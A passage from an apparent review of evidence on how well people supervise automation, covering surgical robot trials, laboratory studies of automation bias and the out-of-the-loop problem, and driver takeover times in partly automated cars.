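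The robot placed implants more accurately than surgeons working by hand, but its patients had far more dislocations. These patients scored better on some measures of hip function during the first year, but the advantage was gone by the second. In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, one of the main muscles that steady the hip. Honl and colleagues blame muscle damage for the dislocations.

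A plan for cutting bone doesn't include the muscle around it, so a surgeon could have checked every millimetre of these plans and found nothing wrong. If the cutter tore the tendon, a surgeon who saw it coming could have pressed stop. But the stop button couldn't have prevented damage caused by pulling muscle aside to make room for the robot.

The complication figures leave out the 13 patients whose surgeons switched to manual work, so they no longer compare the two randomly assigned groups. But even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, the robot group's dislocation rate would be 11 of 74, or 15%, still about four times the manual rate.

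The trial took place at one hospital, which is a better reason for caution. *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip* lists two surgeons, who reached the hip from the front and side. An American ROBODOC trial in 1998 approached it from behind, which disturbs different muscles. Manual surgery can also injure patients. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* cites a ROBODOC study in which five patients in the manual group had a thigh bone broken during the operation.

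Later reviews add less evidence than they seem to. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy* pooled randomised trials and counted 12 dislocations with robots and 4 with manual surgery. If the pool includes Honl and colleagues' trial, as seems likely from the totals, that trial accounts for 11 of the 12 robotic dislocations. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, cites a comparison more favourable to robots. Among more than 16,000 matched patients, 0.09% of the robotic group returned to hospital with a dislocation, against 0.39% of the others. But hospitals did not assign those patients at random, and surgeons guide the tool with most of today's hip robots, so the result is weak evidence about robots that mill alone.

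### Stopping the robot and protecting the patient

*Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022) reviews 21 studies of knee robots. Surgeons reported abandoning the robotic operation only with robots that cut by themselves. The table combines the review's figures with those from the hip trial and the American trial of TSolution One.

| Robot | Operations | Abandoned, wholly or partly |
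|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC, hips (Honl and colleagues) | 74 | 13 (18%) |
| ROBODOC, knees (Chun and colleagues, 2011) | about 100 | 22 (22%) |
| ROBODOC, knees (Singapore trial) | 31 | 3 (10%) |
| CASPAR, a German robot, knees | 70 | 1 (1%) |
| TSolution One, knees (American trial) | 115 | 8 (7%) |

The consequences of abandoning a robotic operation depend heavily on when the team stops. Of the 22 operations that Chun and colleagues abandoned, 2 ended during planning, 5 after the anaesthetic but before the first incision, 5 after the surgeon had opened the knee, and 10 after milling had begun. A patient whose robotic operation ends during planning has lost some time and been exposed to radiation from a scan, but little else. Once milling has begun, the surgeon has to finish the robot's work by hand.

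Abandoning the robot can go wrong even when it stops exactly as it should. Liow and colleagues report that one of their 31 robotic patients (3.2%) needed early repeat surgery because of technical errors after the team abandoned the robot. The shin component sat too far towards the outside of the leg, and surgeons had to replace it after 20 months.

The number of abandoned operations is also a poor guide to how many errors surgeons catch, because problems with the machine or the anatomy often forced the decision. In the Singapore trial, one case was a motor failure and the other two were technical errors involving the robot's reach around the shin bone. In the American trial, the robot never cut in three cases, because someone shut it off by accident in one and it failed its check for working room in the other two. In the remaining five, the robot milled the thigh bone before the team finished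 the shin bone partly or wholly by hand.

*Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* describes ten more abandoned operations, on patients whose knees had been damaged by bleeding into the joint. In six, registration failed because the bones were so deformed that the points it needed no longer existed. In the other four, the tendon below the kneecap got in the way during milling. Failed registration is a good point to stop because the robot has not cut anything yet. When the tendon is in the way, the outcome depends on whether someone stops the cutter before or just after it touches the tendon.

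Surgeons have not always intervened in time to prevent injuries. A review by Nogalo and colleagues lists five injuries among the 32 patients who had robotic knee surgery in a 2007 trial by Park and Lee, including a torn tendon below the kneecap, a broken kneecap and a nerve injury. In a later trial, 2 of the 50 patients in the robotic group had abrasions of the same tendon. The review gives no matching figures for the manual groups in these trials, so it can't show how many of the injuries were due to the robot.

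The American trial of TSolution One went better. Innolitics reports that none of the 115 patients had any of seven serious complications, which puts the rate below about 2.6% by the calculation for runs without failures. The researchers had expected a rate of up to 7.6%, based on published work. But the trial had no manual surgery group. In the trial, 13.0% of legs were more than 3° from the plan. The researchers compared this with 32% in older studies of manual surgery, but those studies measured the distance from a straight leg, which is not always what the surgeon planned.

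American safety reports on hip robots also suggest that being able to stop a robot doesn't always protect the patient. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* examined 521 reports from 2017 to 2021. Surgeons switched to manual work in 71 of them, and 77 described an injury to the patient. Nobody knows how many operations went without trouble, so the rate of either can't be calculated from these counts.

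### Do surgeons correct the plans?

None of these trials reports how often surgeons changed a plan before approving it. Rajashekhar K T and colleagues operated on 624 knees with a robot designed for last-minute adjustments. They explain which adjustment suits which problem, but not how many knees needed adjustments. Park and colleagues do not give a figure for their 60 knees either. THINK Surgical could probably calculate how often plans change by comparing its drafts with the plans that surgeons signed. The result would need careful interpretation, since a surgeon who moves an implant by 1 mm may be correcting an error or following a personal preference.

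These researchers also didn't plant errors in the plans to test whether surgeons would notice them. The closest thing to such a test was an unintended software fault in a handheld knee robot, which 11 of the reports that Rowe and Rowe studied described in early 2025. The software failed to warn surgeons when a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone, which can lead to a fracture. In one case the surgeon made an aggressive cut and smoothed the bone by hand. None of the other reports described harm to the patient.

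The 11 reports can't show how many bad plans went unnoticed, because a surgeon who failed to notice the missing warning would have had nothing to report. They therefore don't establish that surgeons catch such errors by themselves. Seven of the reports arrived on a single day, which suggests that the manufacturer submitted them as a batch.

A proper test of whether surgeons catch errors would be cheap, because it needs no patients. Researchers could mix a few faulty draft plans, with a misplaced landmark or an implant tilted by 5°, with good ones and ask surgeons to sign them. They could also shift the registration on a plastic knee by 3 mm and see whether the surgeon stops the robot before it cuts.

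## Laboratory experiments on people who supervise automation

For decades, psychologists have planted errors in laboratory tasks to see whether the person supervising the automation would find them, which nobody did in the surgical trials. Most participants are students who supervise a simulated plant or aircraft for a few hours, in conditions very different from those in an operating theatre. However, the experiments can directly measure the proportion of errors that people catch.

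### Bainbridge's irony

Much of this research follows up an argument about process plants and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. This usually includes the hardest job, stepping in when something unusual goes wrong. Operators also get less practice, because the machine now does the ordinary work that used to maintain their skills.

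An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new value with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was clumsy.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for this, and neither does a driver who has to take back control from an automated car.

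Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person, the person can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". STAR's operator had a mild version of this problem, with only a flat image to compare with the robot's three-dimensional map.

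Bainbridge recommended that a plant shut itself down where stopping is cheap and simple, and that operators control it by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. She also argued that machines should fail obviously, because a control system that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

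*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on examples and other people's studies, and the argument fits some supervisors better than others. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, so it fits a quiet night shift at a power station better than it fits a surgeon who has a new stitch to inspect every two or three minutes.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Their participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to recommend a choice. They varied how much control participants kept over the decisions. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to decide by themselves.

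People who had used the expert system took longer to decide after it failed, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. Psychologists use the term "out-of-the-loop performance problem" when people who have been supervising automation are worse at resuming a task than people who have been doing it all along. Lost skills, inattention and poorer feedback could all contribute. Endsley and Kiris thought situation awareness was lower most likely because people were passively receiving answers instead of working them out.

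Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the group that lost the most had used a "consensual" expert system, a form of approval gate that acted once the person agreed. Agreeing to decisions evidently did not keep people as ready to take over as making them would have.

The experiment tested how well people resumed work after a breakdown. It didn't measure how often they would spot a wrong recommendation from a system that was still running.

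### A wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

Manzey and colleagues tested both abilities. They trained 56 engineering students to look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but any of nine faults could occur, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. When an alarm sounded, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which the student controlled the affected part by hand. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

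The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and each of the others had a different computer aid:

| Group | What the aid did | What the student did | Wrong on the test fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Diagnosed, planned and acted | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | Named the fault | Planned and acted | 6 of 14 |
| Advice | Named the fault and listed the actions needed | Acted | 7 of 14 |
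| Action | Did all this and, if the student confirmed, carried out the actions | Confirmed | 5 of 14 |

All the students worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. The aids were available only in the middle three blocks and diagnosed all 18 faults correctly. The fourth block also had a seventh fault, which the aids misdiagnosed. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis, which usually meant opening two to four readings.

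The aids worked well when they were right. Students with an aid diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91% for those working manually. The action group was fastest, taking 21 seconds to order the right repair, while the other aided groups took about 28. It also kept the oxygen level within limits for longer.

But 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, and only 57% caught the error. Thirteen of the 14 students working manually diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult. The three aids did not differ significantly, though groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Students who only had to confirm a complete plan did about as well as those who received a diagnosis and had to plan everything else.

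The aid may still have been worth having. It was wrong on 1 fault in 19, and students accepted 43% of its wrong diagnoses, so they would repair about 2% of all faults wrongly. Students working manually got about 9% wrong. If students kept accepting wrong diagnoses at the same rate, the aid would have to be wrong about 21% of the time before it led to more wrong repairs than manual work. A machine with a poor supervisor can therefore still outperform a person working alone, though this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they might not be on a real spacecraft.

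### Looking without seeing

Failure to check could explain only seven of the 18 errors, in which the students had skipped some of the necessary readings. In the other 11, the students had opened every reading they needed, and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

Students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Those who missed it had spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had kept up the routine of checking but stopped paying attention to what they saw.

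They tested this idea on 88 new students, all using the action aid. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one had understood the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway.

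A log of which screens a supervisor opened is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor checked anything. In the earlier experiment, such a log would have shown 11 complete reviews by students who then ordered the wrong repair.

### Combining 18 experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that three of them helped publish in 2014. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it automates later stages of a task, more stages, or the same stages more fully. The meta-analysis tested the lumberjack effect, the idea that a higher degree of automation helps more while it works and does more harm when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

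The experiments measured everything from seconds to error counts, so the researchers converted the results to rankings and used Kendall's tau. Tau measures how consistently two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions in an experiment. Let C be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition had the better result, and D the number in which it had the worse result. If there are no ties,

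tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

A tau of 1 means that more automation always went with a better result, −1 means that it always went with a worse one, and 0 means that neither direction was more common. If there are ties, the denominator becomes √(A × B), where A is the number of pairs that differ in automation and B is the number that differ in the result.

Manzey and colleagues' experiment is a good example. In the last block, all the students went back to working manually. Compared with the first block, the diagnosis and advice groups had become better at controlling the oxygen, while the action group had become slightly worse. The first two groups therefore tie, and both beat the third. C is 0, D is 2, A is 3 and B is 2, so

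tau = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82.

Tau measures how consistent an effect is rather than its size, so the figure would be the same even if the action group had let the oxygen run out.

Averaging the taus from each experiment gave these results:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
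| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance but worsen situation awareness and performance after a breakdown. The benefit is better established than the costs. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, didn't change in four, and rose in two. The researchers counted any difference that was not statistically significant as no change, so some of those four may have had a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

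The researchers found no level below which automation was free of risk, and concluded that each increase in automation seemed to make taking over somewhat harder. The average results also count against the popular idea that a medium level is best.

### Where the harm begins

The meta-analysis also suggested that harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A machine that asks a person to approve its plan has crossed this boundary, because it must select a plan before offering it. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of the boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

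The second of those figures is weakly supported, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers carried out both. In one of them, the life-support experiment, performance declined one level of automation later than the boundary would suggest. Students whose aid recommended actions took over as well as those whose aid only gave a diagnosis, and only the group whose aid carried out the actions did worse. Endsley and Kaber found something similar in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), where recovery suffered mainly when the automation carried out the task.

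The evidence for the boundary is better when the machine gives wrong advice than when it breaks down. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on airline pilots dealing with ice in a simulator. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that something didn't fit. Wrong advice hurt their performance more when the aid also recommended an action.

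These results suggest that a person who approves a machine's plans faces two separate risks. The person may find it harder to reject a recommended action than a diagnosis, and may lose the skill needed to take over if the machine also carries out the action. A surgeon who approves a robot's plan and then lets the robot operate faces both risks.

### Do levels predict anything in complex work?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that such findings apply to professionals. Their doubts grew out of a series of simulator studies, which they trace back to 1997 in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018).

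Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only 4 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. These four showed no consistent pattern. Among air traffic controllers, the degree of automation made no difference to any of the six outcomes. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, pilots did better with more automation as long as it worked. In one of the two experiments with military personnel, routine performance got worse with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the levels might predict how students perform simple tasks, but were a poor guide for designing nuclear plants.

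Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), which tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator. As Wickens and colleagues describe it, a computer system helped crews test a nuclear plant's pressure relief system, with four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was fully manual. At some point a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse, and their situation awareness was better.

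Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computer system helping the crew did not, so nobody had to cope with faulty automation.
- The test of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what they currently were.
- The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference.
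- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off.

The first objection is the most important for supervision. A computer that works properly should help people deal with a broken valve. The researchers would have had to make the computer recommend a wrong step to find out whether it makes people worse supervisors. The objection about ratings is weaker because it relies on self-reports.

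The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the findings may hold for simple work, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the findings' relevance to complex work is still an open question. The debate has since shifted to what should count as an automation failure.

Researchers also disagree about whether levels are useful to designers. The engineer David Kaber, who helped develop one of the scales, agreed that the experimental results were inconsistent. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he defended levels by arguing that they are handy, that researchers have nothing better to offer, and that finer-grained models might predict behaviour more accurately. He also pointed out that the car industry had adopted a scale.

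Jamieson and Skraaning replied that adding detail to a faulty concept won't make it accurate, and that lacking a replacement is no reason to keep a theory the evidence doesn't support. They also gave examples of practitioners who had tried levels and dropped them. Several airlines first defined rigid levels for their pilots, but found that pilots use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in combinations that don't fit a single ordered scale. At a workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

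The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already recommended in 2012 that the military stop using levels of autonomy to guide design. The surgical scales have the same problem as the airlines' definitions. The division of work still matters, and designers should describe it directly, including who selects an action, who carries it out and who can stop it.

### Pilots who kept the final decision

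*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested an arrangement of this kind on 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to follow a flight path, watch lights and gauges, and attack ground targets. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon.

Hancock automated only the attacks. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer released the weapon too. The pilots still had to watch it, because Hancock had told them he would ask how many targets it had destroyed correctly. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target.

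Pilots who kept the final decision responded faster to the lights and gauges than those under full automation (3.28 seconds on average, versus 3.81), but they followed the flight path less accurately. Hancock thinks the results support leaving weapon release to the pilot, but a half-second advantage on a different task is weak evidence, and the flight-path result favors full automation. Attacks were nearly perfect in every condition, so a difference between conditions would have been hard to detect.

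The experiment gives stronger support for leaving the final decision to pilots if noticing an error and stopping it are counted separately. Under full automation, 11 of the 12 pilots correctly reported how many targets the computer had destroyed, so nearly all of them seem to have noticed the wrong weapon. Their catch rate was zero because the computer had already fired it, and full automation, unlike partial automation, gave them no way to refuse.

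These pilots were probably more vigilant than they would be at work. They expected a question about the targets, a target appeared about once a minute, and each automated trial lasted only six minutes.

### A drill that stops itself

A person can also do nearly all of the work while a machine intervenes to prevent errors. Psychologists in Berlin and surgeons in Leipzig tested this in a simulated ear operation. The surgeon drills away infected bone behind the ear, close to the facial nerve and a large vein. Before the operation, someone marks these structures on a scan. A navigation system then tracks the drill and stops it when it reaches the edge of the safe area.

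In the first experiment, 14 advanced medical students and newly qualified doctors each operated once with the system and once without it. They injured the vein in three of the 14 unassisted operations and injured nothing with the system. If the system made no difference, all three injuries would occur in unassisted operations one time in eight, so the figures alone are not strong evidence. But the result is believable, because a drill that stops at the edge of the safe area ought to prevent such injuries.

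The system also lengthened operations, which took 100 minutes on average compared with 64 without it, and participants found them much more frustrating. The main reason seems to have been false stops, for example when the tracking camera lost sight of the drill. Each time, the participant had to look up from the microscope and work out why the drill had stopped. Participants also answered fewer questions correctly about the patient's anatomy, though three other measures of situation awareness showed no clear difference. When seven experienced surgeons tried the system, it improved the quality of their work but again slowed them down.

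In a second experiment, 21 medical students practised the operation five times, about half of them with the system, and then all operated without it. Nobody in either group injured anything, and the researchers found that practising with the system had no significant effect on how well the students had learned. The students still did the drilling themselves when they used the system, whereas Bainbridge's argument implies that people lose skills when automation does the work.

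These experiments don't measure how often the surgeon catches errors, because the system caught them. A harder test would be to put the safe boundary in the wrong place, as a registration error could in a real operation, and see whether the surgeon stopped before the drill reached the nerve.

### When the highlighting fails

A 2025 experiment in simulated air traffic control complicates the idea that less automation is safer. Its 192 participants had to find conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. One aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left the participant to resolve the conflicts, and another resolved the conflicts itself. Some participants had one aid and some had both. The automation failed only once.

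People with the highlighting aid coped worst when it failed, although by the lumberjack effect they should have coped best, because they still chose and carried out every action. The share of participants who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher when the highlighting failed than when the aid that resolved conflicts failed. The researchers suggest that participants had relied on the highlighting to show them where to look. Without it, they had no reason to examine the conflicting aircraft, so being free to choose an action did not help them.

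The same danger arises when software fails to highlight a bleed on a brain scan. In the life-support experiment, too, the aid that only named the fault misled students about as often as the other aids did. Keeping people in charge of actions may preserve their ability to take over, but it doesn't protect them from bad information.

If the highlighting kept working, participants with both aids noticed the failure of the other aid 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had that aid alone, and missed it 8 percentage points less often. But if both aids failed together, participants missed the failure 15 points more often than people who had never had the highlighting. Two aids that rely on the same camera or scan could fail together.

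### What helped people catch errors

Letting people see the machine fail produced the clearest improvement. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, 42 of the 44 who had seen the early failure caught it (95%), compared with 35 of the other 44 (80%). Those who had seen the early failure also checked more thoroughly, opening 97% of the necessary readings throughout the session, compared with 92% for the others.

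Bainbridge had warned against making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Trust did fall sharply after the early failure, and it recovered slowly over the next 15 or so correct diagnoses. But participants kept checking thoroughly even as their trust returned. One planted failure during training seems to avoid most of the problem Bainbridge described, at least over the two hours of the longest sessions.

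A compulsory delay may also help. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment with an earlier version of the life-support task, in which the most automated aid acted by itself unless the student vetoed the action within a fixed time. This is nominally weaker supervision than an approval gate, but these students spent more time checking diagnoses than students whose aid only gave advice, and they took over better when the automation broke down. The delay may explain this, since students could not speed up the repair by confirming quickly. Differences in time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret, but an approval gate that stays locked for the first 20 seconds would be easy to test.

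All the students in the life-support experiments were told to check the aid, but this was not enough by itself to ensure that they caught a wrong diagnosis. Leaving them more of the work after the diagnosis didn't clearly help either.

NASA training slides recommend transparency, meaning that the machine shows what it is doing and why, to reduce the problems that follow a failure. The evidence is mixed. When people rerouted a simulated convoy on the advice of a software agent, seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency if they already had complete information. Adding information that made the situation ambiguous seemed to make them more complacent. People also have to read an explanation attentively. The students who opened every reading and still missed the error had all the information they needed.

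## Partly automated cars and the driver who must take over

Millions of drivers now supervise automation on public roads, most of them without training for it. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, contrasts them with pilots, who retrain when their aircraft gets new automation. Pilots may also have several minutes to diagnose a fault, while drivers often have a few seconds.

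### The SAE driving levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the car industry's scale of automation, known as J3016, which was the model for the surgical levels. The current version is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). An earlier summary, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, distinguishes the levels mainly by who does each of three jobs:

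| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the automation can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Shared | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver, when asked |
| 4 | Car, in some conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, in all conditions | Car | Car |

According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a typical Level 2 system keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance in a motorway traffic jam. The driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take control at any time.

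At Level 3, the car does all the driving within set limits, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The person becomes a "fallback-ready user". Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* states that this person must respond in time when the car asks for help and must also be able to notice failures in the vehicle itself. A Level 3 driver may therefore read or watch a film, but not sleep.

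A Level 2 driver has to stay vigilant and spot the car's errors without being alerted to them, while a Level 3 driver has to drop whatever else they are doing and take over at short notice. If a Level 3 car doesn't detect that it has reached its limits, it won't alert the driver, who is best placed to notice the problem but may be looking at a phone.

At both levels, the car adjusts its path and speed without waiting for the driver's approval, so the driver controls it by interrupting. The driver may not know what the car is about to do. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), raises this problem with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which needs constant supervision despite its name. The agency is investigating whether FSD gives drivers adequate warning of what it will do.

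### How far a car travels in five seconds

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), a car covers 150 metres in five seconds. The driver then still has to stop it. Braking hard on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², takes

30² / (2 × 8) = 56 metres.

A driver with a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead therefore has (150 − 56) / 30 = 3.1 seconds in which to start braking.

| Driver starts braking after | Distance left | Result |
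|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 60 m | Stops 4 m short |
| 4 seconds | 30 m | Hits the lorry at 74 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 0 m | Hits the lorry at 108 km/h |

A one-second delay in taking over can turn a near miss into a crash that could easily be fatal, so an average takeover time is not much use for judging safety if some drivers take a second or two longer.

### How long takeovers take

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

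In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds. An analysis of 520 cases from the research literature found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 34 metres in 1.14 seconds, 82 metres in 2.72 seconds, and nearly 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

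Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers in heavy traffic with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need 5.9 seconds.

Giving everyone a longer warning helps only up to a point. Drivers with more time respond later but drive better once they take over. But if the warning comes too early, they may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a safety margin. That would suit slow drivers better than a fixed warning, but only if the car's prediction is right when the driver is unusually slow.

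### What other activities do

What drivers are doing before a takeover request affects how quickly they respond, especially if it occupies their hands. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, pooled studies of Level 3 driving. Takeovers were slower by 0.63 standard deviations when drivers had to put something down first, and by 0.33 when the activity was visual. If the standard deviation is about 1.1 seconds, putting down a phone or a book adds roughly 0.7 seconds, in which a car travelling at about 30 metres per second covers 21 metres.

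*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, also found that drivers take over more slowly when they are using a handheld device or doing a visual task. They responded faster if the request to take over included a sound or vibration, or if they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. Age had no consistent effect on response time.

The effect of traffic on takeover time is harder to assess. In the experiment with young drivers, going from light to heavy traffic added almost a second, while a phone conversation in light traffic added less than 0.2 seconds. But *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to faster takeovers, perhaps because drivers are more alert in it.

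Most experiments also assign a single activity, but people in real cars move between several. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study of 32 people, found that the variety of activities and frequent switching between them both affected takeovers.

### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

A driver can take over quickly and still steer badly. The review of 51 studies found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering, more wandering within the lane, and moderately more crashes. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites earlier work in which some warning displays led drivers to react faster but drive worse.

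Because hasty reactions are correlated with crashes, a car maker can't show that takeovers are safe by reporting only how quickly drivers touch the controls. Many of the studies that Shi and Bengler collected did not report systematically on what happened next. Emergencies can cause both hasty reactions and crashes, so the correlation may be poor evidence about the effect of reaction speed itself, and it doesn't mean that drivers should take their time in an emergency.

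### Workload, glances and distraction

At Level 2, the driver's attention matters before anything goes wrong. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, 19 of them on real roads and 22 in simulators. They compared partial automation with manual driving and expressed the differences in standard deviations:

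| Outcome with partial automation | Average difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | No |
| Looking away from the road or other driving-related areas | 0.51 more | Yes |
| Other activities, all studies | 0.28 more | Yes |
| Other activities, road studies only | 0.11 more | No |
| Other activities, simulator studies only | 0.76 more | Yes |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in workload runs from 0.08 higher to 0.15 lower, so Level 2 is unlikely to make driving much less demanding on average. The work of supervising the car may replace some of the work of driving it.

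The evidence on distraction is weaker than the overall figure suggests. It depends heavily on three groups of simulator participants, who faced no risk of a real crash. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the results on activities other than driving, meaning that studies with no clear effect were less likely to be published. The data from real roads are compatible with anything from slightly less distraction to slightly more. The averages may also hide differences between drivers. One road study found no overall difference, but drivers already used to Level 2 spent more time on other activities when it was on.

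The increase in looking away is better established, with no sign of publication bias. A driver who glances at the instrument panel may be supervising the car properly. But US distraction guidelines treat glances longer than two seconds as a concern, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time. Vasta and Biondi did not measure how many hazards drivers missed.

The Macquarie University study that Downes described did test hazard recognition. Participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. With automation, they rated their situation awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Drivers who overestimate their awareness have little reason to look up more often. The drives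 were short, so the experiment can't show whether people judge their awareness more accurately after months with the same car.

### When drivers do step in

Drivers on real roads often intervene without waiting for a warning. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers, mostly with manufacturers' own assistance systems. From these they selected 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. Of the takeovers in which the driver braked or steered, 65.6% began before the automation switched off.

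The danger of a collision often kept growing after the driver took control. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 40-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives four seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

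Some of this is unavoidable because brakes take time to slow a car. But it shows that a driver has to step in before the last moment when the automation could still have avoided a crash.

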